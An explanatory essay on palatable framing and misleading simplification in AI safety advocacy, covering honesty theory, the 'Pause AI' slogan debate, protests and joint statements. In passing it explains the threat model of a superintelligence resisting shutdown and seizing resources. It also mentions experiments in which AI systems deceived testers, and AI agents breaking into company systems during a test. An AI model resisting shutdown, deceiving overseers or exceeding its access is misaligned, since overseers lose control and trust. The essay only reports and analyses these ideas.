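# Palatable framing and misleading simplification in AI safety communication

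## How a true statement can mislead

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Many people in the field worry most about extinction risk, the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Since chatbots became popular in late 2022, these people have had to explain this worry to legislators, journalists and voters, most of whom had never encountered it outside films and few of whom had time for a long explanation. So they shorten the argument, leave out the doubts, appeal to the authority of famous scientists, or begin with a harm the audience already knows about. Palatable framing means presenting an unusual idea in the form an audience will most readily accept.

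Doctors and teachers simplify every day, and few people object. But a shortened claim is a misleading simplification if it leaves listeners with a less accurate belief, even if its words are true. People who fully agree about the danger of AI disagree, sometimes bitterly, about where palatable framing becomes misleading.

### The claim and why it travels badly

AI companies train a system by adjusting an enormous number of internal settings until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behavior rule by rule. Nobody can reliably tell from those settings what the system will aim at in a situation its makers never tried. A system that aims at slightly the wrong thing is a nuisance as long as people can correct it or switch it off. The worry is about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Staying switched on and acquiring money and computing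 power would help such a system achieve almost any goal, and people who tried to stop it would be in the way. Even without hating anyone, it could kill people by acting to prevent interference or by using the land and energy they need for something else.

Researchers dispute every step of this. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces much of the disagreement to different estimates of one risk. People who work on "alignment" (getting an AI's goals to match human ones) generally think that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build agents wholly beyond human control. People who work on bias and discrimination in AI tend to think the chance of that is negligible for the foreseeable future. They also complain that the first group never describes how AI would cause extinction, assigns probabilities without evidence, and makes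 claims that admit no uncertainty. These complaints are partly about how people talk, so a more careful speaker could meet some of them without changing her mind.

People new to the claim of AI doom face a wide inferential gap, which is the set of steps that a speaker takes for granted and a listener has never met. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post written after Microsoft's Bing Chat had unnerved some of its early users, uses the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent proponent of the claim. Yudkowsky may be reasoning soundly when he says that, under certain assumptions, doom is 99% certain. But the post predicts that his audience will not sit through the assumptions and will "just move on with their busy day, and assume he's crazy."

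Technical knowledge does not close the gap by itself. The same post describes a friend in machine learning, formerly at the AI company DeepMind, who thought that the dangerous systems were about 30 years away or would never come, and that the people who talk about extinction seemed like a cult. Its author has found laypeople surprisingly easy to convince and experts surprisingly hard. These are one person's impressions from conversations and podcasts, but they count against the idea that listeners resist only because they know too little.

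Films add to the problem by making the claim that AI might kill everyone seem familiar. Listeners think of *The Terminator*, so they don't ask what the claim means, and they miss the main concern, that capable systems with slightly wrong goals could do this without any malice.

### Lies, misleading truths, filtered evidence and vagueness

A hypothetical lobbyist thinks extinction is the main danger from AI and puts the chance of it at 10%. In a twenty-minute meeting, a legislator asks whether she is one of those people who think AI could kill everyone, and she says no.

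The philosopher Jennifer Saul (2021), in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, defines lying roughly as knowingly saying something false with the intention to deceive. Her example is a non-expert who says "I'm an expert on statistics." The same person could deliberately mislead by saying "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel," which is true but which the speaker hopes will produce the same false belief. Her book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* uses the example of Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship." If "is" referred only to the present, and the relationship had ended, Clinton misled people without lying.

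The lobbyist can do the same. Suppose the legislator asks only what brings her to his office, and she replies that voice-cloning scams have worried her for years. This is true, but she wants him to conclude, falsely, that scams are the reason for her visit. Her worry about scams is a substituted concern, one that a speaker voices in place of the concern that mainly motivates her. The merit of the proposal to lead with near harms, meaning AI harms that people already face or expect soon, depends partly on whether following it requires speakers to substitute concerns in this way.

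She could also leave him a folder describing twelve real experiments in which AI systems deceived their testers, and leave out forty in which they behaved well. This is filtered evidence, meaning true facts that a speaker selects to support one conclusion while hiding the selection from the listener. No sentence in the folder is misleading on its own. If the legislator knew how she had picked the twelve, he could allow for it, as a juror allows for the fact that a prosecutor calls only prosecution witnesses. But he doesn't know, so he assumes the twelve are a fair sample.

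She could also say that AI may be catastrophic and that the country needs strong safety rules. The legislator thinks of a market crash, his aide thinks of robots, and both agree with her. Listeners fill in the details of a vague statement themselves, so it can leave them with false beliefs even when the speaker doesn't intend to mislead. The field's ordinary vocabulary has the same problem. Bristow and colleagues point out that using "safety" only for extinction implies that a biased law enforcement system isn't a safety issue for the people it harms. They also note that "long term" suggests a distant problem, though loss of control might do significant harm within a decade.

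*Just go ahead and lie* (Saul, 2012) argues that, all else equal, misleading someone with a true statement is no better than lying, because the intention and the result are the same. On this view, a person who feels she must deceive might as well lie. Most people feel that lying is worse, and philosophers test that feeling with the case of a doctor whose dying patient asks after her son. The doctor saw the son alive yesterday and knows that he was killed soon afterward. "He's fine" would be a lie, whereas "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be true, and many people would think better of the doctor for choosing the second. Saul argues that they are mistaken, though she allows exceptions for special contexts such as political interviews.

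Clea Rees went further in 2014 and argued that misleading is generally worse than lying. As Webber (2023) summarizes her argument, conversation obliges a listener to trust both what a speaker asserts and what the speaker implies. A liar exploits the first kind of trust, and a misleader exploits both. Webber himself holds that lying is generally worse. His view has some support from the listener's side, because a legislator who catches the lobbyist misleading him can still get a reliable answer from her next time by asking a precise question, which won't work if he has caught her lying.

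A simplification can mislead without anyone intending it to. A campaigner may believe her slogan and mean no harm by it, yet still leave her audience with a less accurate understanding than they had before.

### A test that looks at the listener

In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Yudkowsky writes that his default had long been never to say anything literally false. He calls this rule the wizard's code, after a passage in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea* in which a wizard may keep the truth to himself but never says anything false. People who see someone keep the rule consistently can believe that person when it matters, and checking each sentence for literal truth is good practice against fooling oneself. But the rule also permits everything the lobbyist did except her flat denial.

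Yudkowsky also worried that the rule against literal falsehoods favors people who can quickly find a true but harmless answer to "How are you?" and fails anyone hiding a fugitive from the Gestapo. Listeners may not value the rule either. He cites seven experiments with 3,883 participants, in which speakers often judged it more ethical to omit information than to tell a well-meant lie, while listeners often judged the opposite. Those lies were meant to help the listener, so the result applies only loosely to lobbying. Still, it is a warning to speakers who think they did nothing wrong because they only left something out. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a reply from 2019, adds that the meaning of ordinary words shifts with context, so a rule against literal falsehoods excludes less than it seems to.

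Yudkowsky proposed being at least as honest as an unusually honest person and, when asked, being frank about the circumstances in which one would lie. He first called this a "Bayesian code of honesty" and then dropped the name. Readers of the discussion took from it a different heuristic, which they called "Bayesian honesty" and which is more useful here. (Bayes's rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.) Under this heuristic, a speaker should not give a listener information that she expects to move the listener's belief in the wrong direction. The speaker has to judge which direction is wrong by her own beliefs, because she has no other standard available.

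The lobbyist's remark about scams and her folder both fail this test, as her lie does. Her talk of catastrophe also fails if she can foresee how the legislator will interpret it. A speaker who devotes every talk to recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media, fails too if her audiences leave believing that she fears political polarization most.

Critics of such a duty reply that any true statement will make someone's beliefs less accurate, so a speaker responsible for every change in belief could say nothing. The phrase "she expects" partly answers this objection by limiting her responsibility to effects she can foresee. But it also leaves the prediction to the speaker, who has the most reason to be optimistic about it. The duty is also harder to apply to a crowd than to a single legislator, because the same sentence will move people in different directions,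 and it is then unclear what moving "in the wrong direction" means.

### Why speakers shorten anyway

In *You Get About Five Words*, Arnold (2019) estimates how much groups of different sizes can communicate. Two colleagues talking at 100 words a minute for three hours every workday can exchange about 4.3 million words in a year. Ten people might all read a couple of books, a hundred might all read several blog posts, and a thousand might all read one. To coordinate thousands, "you have about five words." Arnold says at the start that the numbers are made up and that readers should take the post seriously but not literally. He credits the idea to Catherine Olsson.

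*You get about.… how many words exactly?* (2026) revisits the limit on how many words of a message get through, and suggests that it comes from working memory, which holds four to seven "chunks", and that it applies to listeners with no particular wish to understand. The limit applies again when a listener passes the idea on, because the idea then has to share space with whatever else that person wants to say. Its example is "ML-based superintelligence would kill everyone" (ML is machine learning), which people compress to "AI will kill us" or just "AI doom". "AI will kill us" drops the restriction to superintelligence and turns a "would" that depended on building it into an unconditional "will".

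Daniel Filan, whose objections Arnold reprints, asks why the number should be five rather than ten, and whether it applies to hundreds of people or to millions. A chunk can also be much bigger than a word, and Arnold concedes that five chunks can hold more than five words. Filan's best point is that the number is the easiest thing to take away from the original post, since the title contains "about five" and omits the warning about simplistic poetry. The post, which describes how slogans lose their caveats, had itself become a slogan without its caveat. A commenter on the follow-up gives another example, a Catalan protest song whose Polish version added a warning about using the language of liberation for new oppression. Polish protesters took up the song but largely skipped the warning, which frustrated its author.

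The five-word limit is a rule of thumb with a plausible mechanism, but no measurements support it. It can be used to argue for better slogans or for slower growth, and the dispute over protest slogans like "Pause AI" is partly about which of these conclusions to draw.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, an organization that promotes a movement for using evidence to do the most good, chose slower growth. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) ranks channels by how much of an idea reaches the listener intact. The criteria are how many ideas a channel can carry and in what depth, whether the listener can respond, and whether people change their minds in that setting. A long private conversation does well on all of these criteria, while a heated political exchange on Twitter fails all of them.

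Vaughan's example of harmful simplification is "earning to give", the idea that some people do most good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. A 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page master's thesis had worked through questions such as who would otherwise have taken the job, but newspapers reduced the idea to "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Vaughan grants that the articles reached many times more people than the paper. But he fears that people who meet a crude version first and dislike it will be put off permanently, and that cleverer framing can only partly prevent this. The argument is strongest for a movement that has time to grow slowly, and less useful to someone who thinks a legislature has to act within a few years. It also does little to distinguish harmless misunderstandings from harmful ones.

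Arnold and Vaughan both describe messages that lose detail as they are passed on, but Duncan Sabien describes a failure that can happen without any loss. He invented the word "sazen" for a summary that accurately describes a concept but can't convey it to someone who lacks it, or distinguish it from similar concepts. One of his examples is the sentence "Duncan Sabien is a teacher and a writer." People who know him well agree with it, but strangers picture a typical teacher and a typical writer, neither of which resembles him. Another example is a set of instructions for a backflip, which match exactly what an expert does but also match many movements that would injure a beginner.

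A sazen is an accurate summary that can mislead people who don't already know the idea. It misleads more than a summary that only lacks detail, because it sounds complete. The speaker and the listener both think the listener has understood, so neither has reason to check. "AI might kill us all" works this way. It is a fair summary to someone who knows the argument, but sounds like the plot of a film to someone who doesn't. Sabien reports that warning people about the problem did not help them work out what he meant, but did stop them from being confident in the wrong meaning. This is only his own experience, but the claim is modest and believable.

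Climate scientists faced the same difficulty decades earlier. In 1989 Stephen Schneider told the magazine *Discover* that scientists must include all their doubts, but that as human beings who want a better world they also need public support. Winning that support, he said, requires media coverage, and so scary scenarios and little mention of doubt. He said that no formula resolves this conflict and that each scientist has to find the right balance between being effective and being honest. He ended, "I hope that means being both." Opponents reprinted the remark for years, often without its last sentence, so a remark about selective communication was itself quoted selectively. Schneider later recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, supported by articles and books for anyone who wants the full account. Arnold similarly suggests using the five words to get people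 to read more.

Schneider described a pressure to dramatize. People who worry about AI also feel pressure to sound mild, so the same campaign can overstate the danger on placards and understate it in meetings with legislators. The Overton window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of positions that people can voice in public without listeners dismissing them as extreme. A lobbyist who thinks extinction falls outside the window has good reason to talk about scams instead. If her colleagues do the same, the legislator never learns how many of his visitors think AI could cause extinction, and knowing that might have helped persuade him to take the possibility seriously.

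### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a speaker believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, while her listeners start out believing the chance is 1%. She tells them, "AI might kill us all," and they interpret this in three different ways. In a second version, she adds a caveat, such as "I think it probably won't happen, but one chance in ten is far too high." This makes her statement a caveated heuristic, which is a simple rule or claim stated along with where it fails.

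| What listeners hear | Belief afterward | Distance from 10% | Share, bare sentence | Share, with caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI *will* kill us all | 60% | 50 points | 40% | 10% |
| A film plot | 1% | 9 points | 40% | 60% |
| What the speaker meant | 10% | 0 points | 20% | 30% |
| **Average belief** | | | 26.4% | 9.6% |
| **Average error** | | | 23.6 points | 10.4 points |

Before she spoke, the audience's average error was 9 points. After the bare sentence, it is 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.2 × 0, or 23.6 points. The average error has more than doubled, even though one listener in five now understands her.

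The caveat cuts the error to 10.4 points, a large improvement that still leaves the audience slightly worse off than if she had said nothing. Out of every hundred listeners, thirty fewer hear "will", but only ten more understand her, and the other twenty dismiss the whole thing as a film. These figures illustrate Sabien's experience that a warning prevents false confidence much more often than it produces understanding. The thirty listeners who understand her each get 9 points closer to her view, but the ten who still hear "will" each get 41 points further from it, so the total loss is larger than the total gain. With thirty still understanding her, the caveat would have to reduce the group that hears "will" to about six in a hundred for speaking to be better than saying nothing.

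With the caveat, the average belief is 9.6%, almost exactly what the speaker thinks, so a poll that reported only the average would make the talk look like a success. But seven in ten listeners hold some other belief. The alarmed ones pull the average up by 5 points and the indifferent ones pull it down by 5.4, so their errors nearly cancel. The talk passes the Bayesian honesty test if the speaker applies it to the average belief, which moved toward hers, but fails if she applies it to the average error, which grew.

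The size of a listener's error depends on how it is measured. In percentage points, a listener at 60% is much further from 10% than a listener at 1%. As a ratio, the listener at 1% is further off, because 1% is ten times too low and 60% is only six times too high. By that measure, nobody in the audience ends up further off than they began, and even the bare sentence is better than saying nothing. A speaker who fears indifference more than panic will find the ratio natural, while one who fears what frightened people might support will prefer percentage points. Neither choice is dishonest, but she should make it before she sees which measure makes her slogan look better.

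## The slogan "Pause AI" and its missing caveats

A placard has room for only a few words, and many people who protest against advanced AI use the slogan "Pause AI". It is also the name of a campaign group, PauseAI, which began in 2023. Into AI Safety's *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo* describes the early group as a chat server where the founder did some of the work and most other members offered moral support.

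The fullest argument over the slogan is *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* (jacobjacob, Miles and Elmore, 2023), which the forum user jacobjacob set up to work out what to think of protests. Elmore, who organizes protests, trained as an evolutionary biologist. She turned to AI in April 2023, after an open letter called for a pause and polls then showed wide public support. Miles explains AI safety on YouTube. Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, reports that Miles puts the chance of doom between 10% and 90%. Both Elmore and Miles take extinction risk seriously, so they spent most of the conversation on how to talk about it.

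### Specificity and correctness

Miles opened with his own protest sign, which read "Careful Now". He wasn't sure what else would fit on a sign that he could fully endorse. Elmore replied that advocacy is closer to ordinary speech than to science, and that nobody qualifies every statement in ordinary speech. When Miles later suggested that a group seeking wide support might have to give up some correctness, she said it gives up specificity instead. Someone who promises to be home this evening tells the truth without naming an hour, and Elmore argued that advocates can likewise push in a direction without giving exact coordinates.

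Her distinction works for statements, but "Pause AI" is a demand, which is neither true nor false. It can still mislead listeners about the danger or about what the protesters want. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from a few months later, Elmore said she meant an indefinite, worldwide halt to developing AI more advanced than what already existed. That would leave current chatbots running. But in the dialogue, when Miles worried that people would hear a call to halt all development and deployment, she answered that she did mean both, though she qualified this with "I think". These are different policies, and a passerby can't tell from the sign which one she wants.

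Elmore's second argument makes this matter less. She thinks people rarely take away the policy itself, but rather the more general message that AI is dangerous, that there is a solution that doesn't involve building it, and that supporting that solution is feasible. A speaker can be confident of all this while remaining unsure how a pause would work. She also thinks the slogan is hard to misread in a harmful way, because most things a listener might imagine under "pause" would be good. A message about alignment can backfire, as when someone hears "we need safe AI" as encouragement to build AI faster. Her larger aim is to shift the burden of proof, so that developers have to show their systems are safe before going ahead, and a blunt slogan may do that better than a detailed proposal.

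The most personal of Miles's three objections was that it felt almost dishonest to yell for a policy when he gave at least a 20% chance that it would make things worse. A policy with those odds can still be well worth supporting, but yelling for it suggests more confidence than he had. Elmore's point about the broader takeaway partly answers this objection, because Miles was much surer that AI is dangerous than that a pause would help, but it doesn't address his concern about tone.

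By the middle of the conversation, Miles accepted that pausing was better than not pausing. He still doubted that *advocating* a pause made the world better, because politics is so chaotic that he couldn't tell whether a campaign would help or hurt. Elmore mentioned a co-organizer of the next protest who wasn't sure a pause was good but was more sure that advocating one was. The co-organizer comes closer to deceiving people than Miles would have by protesting, because anyone who sees him with a placard will conclude that he is confident in the policy on it. He has to defend himself by saying that people mostly learn the general warning from him, which he does believe.

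He also relies on a forecast of how his words will change public debate. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* criticizes people who make the same kind of forecast for the opposite purpose. They make a weaker claim than they believe, hoping that their real view will become acceptable to say later. If Miles is right about how unpredictable politics is, both plans depend on forecasts that nobody can make reliably.

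Miles's second objection was that the slogan sounds like opposition to AI in general. He thinks most AI has been good and will stay good for at least a while, and he wanted to protect the narrow systems he called "sponge safe", which could improve or save many lives. Elmore said she wasn't very concerned if people came away with a view of AI biased toward danger, because she could communicate only so much and prioritized the warning. This admission is awkward under the Bayesian honesty test, because she foresees that her listeners will be misled and accepts it. She could reply that the same listeners will end up closer to the truth about what matters most.

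One reader of the dialogue compared AI to a plane that its engineers give more than a 10% chance of failing catastrophically, which nobody would board even to see their family. Another answered that narrow AI is more like texting your family, and that people who want to ground the plane should take care not to ban phones as well. The first reader thought precision wasn't worth it, because companies would exploit any exemption by presenting a powerful general system as technically narrow. That is a stronger reason to keep exemptions out of a law than out of public messaging, because the wording of a slogan doesn't give companies a legal loophole.

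The third objection was about weak arguments. Miles said that if you make one strong claim, opponents must answer it or ignore you, but if you make three, they can answer the weakest and appear to win. He wanted to keep the argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person across most tasks, separate from everything else. He argued for treating AGI differently from earlier technology because it might compress fifty years of invention into one, and because it might pursue what *it* wants, whereas ordinary technology gets people more of what they want. If an argument would apply equally to the internet, opponents can reply that the internet turned out fine.

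Elmore agreed that this could weaken the case with people who know and like technology, but she doubted that it did in public campaigning, because many people don't believe that technology has always turned out well. Each of them was probably right about the audience they knew best. But a slogan reaches both audiences, and a pause would need the cooperation of software engineers.

### The protest at Meta

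On September 29, 2023, Elmore led about 25 people, including Miles, to Meta's building in San Francisco. Meta had been publishing the weights of its language models, the internal settings that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and the company can't take them back, so the organizers called publishing them "irreversible proliferation". Their core message was "Meta, don't share your model weights."

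Elmore thought the slogan was simple and clear, and she had made sure that people who wanted the full statement could find it. She called the resulting confusion astonishing. Some people who cared about the issue disliked the activist tone, while others found it too technical. On Twitter, critics implied that she was racist for supposedly claiming that foreign companies couldn't build models as powerful as Meta's. She doubted that they meant it in good faith. She concluded that in such a charged setting, people will use any opening you give them to object.

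Asking Meta to withhold its weights makes sense only if some people who would misuse them couldn't make equally good ones themselves. Almost nobody in any country could, because training a leading model is so expensive. The placard had no room to explain this, so a critic could supply a more insulting version of the missing premise. A caveat would have helped a confused passerby, but it would also have given someone looking for a fight another phrase to quote, and people who read only the critic's paraphrase would never have seen it.

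The demand at Meta was more specific than "Pause AI" because it named a company and an act. People still misread it badly, which supports Elmore's view that added detail creates new ways to go wrong. The support is limited, because this is her own recollection and nobody counted how many onlookers understood. The misreading may also have had other causes, since "model weights" is a technical phrase and the open-source developers she was criticizing had a direct interest in attacking her.

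Targeting a specific company also helped the Meta protest get press coverage, even though critics distorted its message. Reporters were so interested that Elmore could barely keep up. The next protest, in a San Francisco park, was part of an international day of protest aimed at a British summit on AI safety, and it drew less press attention than the organizers expected. Elmore told The Inside View that people find it easier to follow a clear conflict with a company right in front of them. She also suspected that some of the reporters already had things they wanted to say about Meta.

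A later protest at OpenAI raised a different problem, because this time the organizers' own publicity contained the error. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore explains that she had to correct the description of the event, kept a demand about military work, and decided to have an employee check all future communications. A critic thought she should have done more, and she was hurt by a planned post that she read as accusing her of lying or manipulation. Her defense of "Pause AI" doesn't cover a case like this, because limited space excuses a campaigner for leaving out policy details but not for misstating what a company did.

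### Adding a caveat

The dialogue also considered a repair. If a mass audience takes in about five words, "Pause AI" leaves three to spare, and one participant proposed spending them on "PauseAI: but not sure". Another called this a terrible idea. The objection that followed was that generic uncertainty wastes words which could carry concrete detail, as in "Pause Frontier AI", "Pause AGI" or "Pause God-like AI". ("Frontier" AI means the most advanced systems at any given time.)

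Adding "frontier" to the slogan is much more useful than adding "but not sure", because it limits what the demand covers. It exempts the software that reads X-rays, which addresses much of Miles's worry about sponge-safe systems. "But not sure" describes the speaker's state of mind, and a listener can't learn from it where the demand stops applying. Of the two, only "Pause Frontier AI" is a caveated heuristic in the useful sense, and it is also easier to shout with conviction.

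Elmore liked "Pause God-like AI", but pointed out that some people think an AI could never be like a god. They would then argue about theology, or conclude that the protest was about something impossible. People outside the industry may not know what "frontier" means. She said that more qualifiers can create more confusion when people basically have the right idea already. The reply was that whether they do might be the point in dispute. Listeners who already understand that the danger comes from future, more capable systems lose little without the qualifier, but those who think the protest is about chatbots in schools need it.

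A qualifier can also change the demand. The writer Scott Alexander had sorted proposals for a pause into types, including a "surgical pause" that would begin when stopping would do the most good. The word "surgical" changes the demand from stopping now to continuing until an unspecified later time, though it sounds like a modest refinement. Elmore said the term caused her a lot of problems because people kept asking why she didn't support that version. She answered that nobody knows when the best moment is, and compared the plan to braking just before a cliff whose position you don't know. She added that government moves too slowly for such timing anyway.

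Some readers of the dialogue thought that placards mostly didn't need caveats. One cited Wittgenstein's idea of language games, in which a sentence's meaning depends on the activity it belongs to, and argued that people know what a protest sign is and don't expect it to contain every qualification. This seems right about most passersby, but it fails when a listener has a reason to ignore the convention, as the critics of the Meta protest did. Other readers worried about friendly listeners, fearing that an oversimplified message would lose the movement the support of machine learning researchers and lead the public to press for shallow measures that politicians could adopt for show.

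Commenters on another forum thread had a similar argument about when AGI will arrive. One said that if the message has to be short, and there is a real possibility that AGI is near, it is better to say "AGI is near". A second objected that "We don't know if AGI is near, but it could be" is also short enough. The first answered that the public would reduce this to "we don't know", which wouldn't lead anyone to act.

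The rounding he described is plausible, but it happens to both sentences. Suppose a speaker thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI within five years. Listeners who round off the careful sentence keep their previous estimate, which might be 5%. Listeners who take the blunt one at face value may go to 90%. The first group ends up 25 points below the speaker's estimate and the second 60 points above it. If five years pass without AGI, which the speaker herself thought more likely than not, the second group will reasonably feel that she misled them, while those who heard "it could be" will have no reason to.

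A third commenter agreed that the careful sentence was too subtle for the general public, but concluded that people should admit they can't convey a true statement in that setting and ask what to do about it. This commenter thought mass advocacy therefore had real drawbacks and shouldn't be undertaken lightly, and accepted simplified slogans only if the campaign follows up with more detail and doesn't use the slogan to suppress other equally true claims. These conditions seem more useful than a rule about word counts. A campaign can meet them with two words on a placard, provided that it answers "which AI, and for how long?" the same way each time someone asks. Elmore gave different answers to Miles and The Inside View, which shows how hard this is even for one person.

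### What persuasion does to the persuader

Miles was at least as worried about the speaker as about what listeners believe. He compared careful thinking to making semiconductors in a clean room, where workers wear masks and pass through an airlock because a speck of dust can ruin the product. He said political argument was more like mud wrestling, which might be just as valuable a skill but didn't feel like something you could do in the same room.

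In Miles's account, you phrase something a certain way because it persuades people, then forget why you chose that phrasing and believe the distorted version. You also start to feel the confidence you had exaggerated. Your identity becomes tied to the position and you have made it hard to back down, so noticing a mistake hurts more. Miles said he sometimes caught himself doing this, although he only explains things in public and isn't trying to fight anyone. He expected that he missed it more often than he caught it.

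This led him to what he called a trilemma. A person can choose truth and honesty, choose pragmatism to get things done in politics, or switch between the two. Each of the first two options gives up something important. He thought the third ends up violating truth and honesty, because it requires a person to keep convenient beliefs separate from true ones, and he didn't trust human minds to do that.

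Elmore couldn't get very worried about contamination. She thought people can switch modes, and that the AI safety community is often paranoid about it, as if one small lapse would end anyone's ability to seek the truth. That fear reminded her of scrupulosity, a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder centered on moral purity, which she has struggled with. She also denied that she was sliding toward whatever was easiest, because protesting had been hard work, open-source developers had been nasty to her, and much of her own community disapproved.

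Her last point answers the charge of laziness better than it answers Miles, because his mechanism doesn't require advocacy to be pleasant. Someone who has sacrificed a lot for a position may find it harder to give up. But his third option is also less demanding than he supposed. Teachers tell children that nothing can travel faster than light without having to believe it themselves, then go back to research in which the exceptions matter. Compartmentalizing becomes dangerous when the speaker has to *feel* the simple version to deliver it well, which is more true of leading a chant than of teaching a class.

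The readers who took this up took extreme positions. One held that people can recover from honest mistakes made in anger or fear, but not from a deliberate decision to deceive themselves. The reply was that people who once preferred a convenient belief do come to want the truth again, and that a person can seek the truth about some subjects while fooling herself about others. The reply is more believable, and it leaves Miles with a problem, because people who fool themselves about a single subject have few ways to notice.

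A comment on *Public intellectuals need to say what they actually believe* describes a subtler version of the same process. People who tell their audience too many unwelcome truths may lose it, so those who keep their audience have learned habits of thought and speech that suit it. These habits make it hard for them to notice when the time has come to say openly what they believe.

The only evidence for any of this is introspection. Elmore's career is the obvious test, but people can read it either way. By 2026 she was executive director of PauseAI US, and Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, introduced her as someone "done giving AI insiders the benefit of the doubt". She accused several respected figures in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, of selling out, and Shapira pushed back on her habit of psychoanalyzing people. This is roughly what one would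 expect from Miles's mechanism. But early in her campaigning, she had already complained to The Inside View that AI companies had captured the people who cared about safety. Her view may have hardened because she kept repeating it, or because she kept seeing evidence for it.

At the end of the conversation, Miles did not want to become an advocate himself, but he wanted somebody to do it. Dividing the work this way lets each person avoid Miles's trilemma, but only if the people in the clean room are willing to correct the people outside it.

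### From two words to a coalition

PauseAI kept the slogan as it grew. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) reported protests in thirteen countries that May, although the London one drew only about 20 people. *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (ReadWrite, 2024) reported that the group's website at the time included a caveat missing from the slogan: AI had "amazing potential" as well as serious risks, including existential catastrophe.

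In February 2026 PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. About 300 people attended at the peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* found widely varied motives among the marchers. Some thought people used AI mostly for frivolous things such as memes and doubted the tools would ever be worth having. A musician suggested licensing AI for legitimate uses only. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI Global, told the crowd that they did not agree on everything, and that when people with such different concerns all say "slow down", it may be time to listen.

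This is close to the opposite of what Miles had asked for. He wanted proud Luddites to have their own organization so he could argue with them in public, and he regretted that the movement was so small that one group had to cover the whole range of views. The range is now wider, and the groups march together. Elmore's broad message made that possible, and growing tenfold is a real achievement for a protest movement. But the mix makes it harder to learn what the protesters believe. A minister watching the march can see that 300 people want AI to slow down, but not how many of them fear extinction and how many dislike memes.

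Reporters have also filled in the missing details themselves. In March 2026 nearly 200 people, including PauseAI members, joined a protest by a separate group, Stop the AI Race, outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. They wanted the company's chief executive to commit publicly to pausing development. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* described the demand in its opening sentence as "a complete stop to AI development", the misreading Miles had predicted. When the group marched again in July, it proposed keeping existing systems in use, pausing the training of larger ones under an international agreement, and moving researchers to narrower applications and safety work. Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gave those details near the end, after calling the group an "anti A.I.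 movement" and quoting a sign that read "stop slop".

Even Transformer, which covers AI policy closely, calls PauseAI an "anti-AI activist group" in *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The article is about a violent attack whose alleged perpetrator had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Nothing suggests that the slogan motivated the attack, and "pause" is a mild word. But an outsider who already thinks PauseAI is against AI will more easily associate the group with the attack.

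Later in 2026, after AI agents had broken into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems during a test that July, Pause AI UK brought hundreds of people to another march in London. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes a marcher named Chris, who said twice that he knew he sounded like science fiction. He wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems until people can do it safely. He said this was separate from cybersecurity, which he also considered important. In speaking to a reporter, he gave details that the slogan omits, including which systems to pause, for how long, and which of his concerns was the main one.

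## Short public statements signed by people who disagree

A joint statement can include more detail than a placard, but each added detail can drive away signers. Organizers want many names, including famous ones, because a legislator who can't judge the argument can still see who accepts it. So they cut whatever potential signers dispute. Readers who see a thousand names under one text may conclude that the signers agree about much more than the text contains.

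Four such texts have shaped the debate about AI since 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, organized the pause letter of March 2023 and the superintelligence statement of October 2025. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement about extinction in May 2023. Employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026.

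| Text | Request | AI company leaders who signed | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Elon Musk, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic | What to do if six months is too short |
| Extinction sentence, 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | How likely, how soon, by what route, what to do |
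| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold | None of those three | Who decides that the conditions hold, and who enforces the ban |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | US support for building tools to control the speed of AI development | The head of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta | Whether to slow down, when, and by how much |

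### Four omissions in one sentence

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no date or probability for extinction, so someone who puts the chance at 1% could sign next to someone who puts it at 50%. It doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction, so one signer may have feared a terrorist using AI to design a virus, while another feared a system escaping human control. It also recommends no policy, which let supporters of a pause sign along with people who thought the safest plan was for their own company to build advanced AI first.

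The organizers left these things out deliberately. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said at the time that a long menu of proposed interventions would have diluted the message. In a short preface, the center added that experts found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement could open up discussion. It also wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took these risks seriously. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.)

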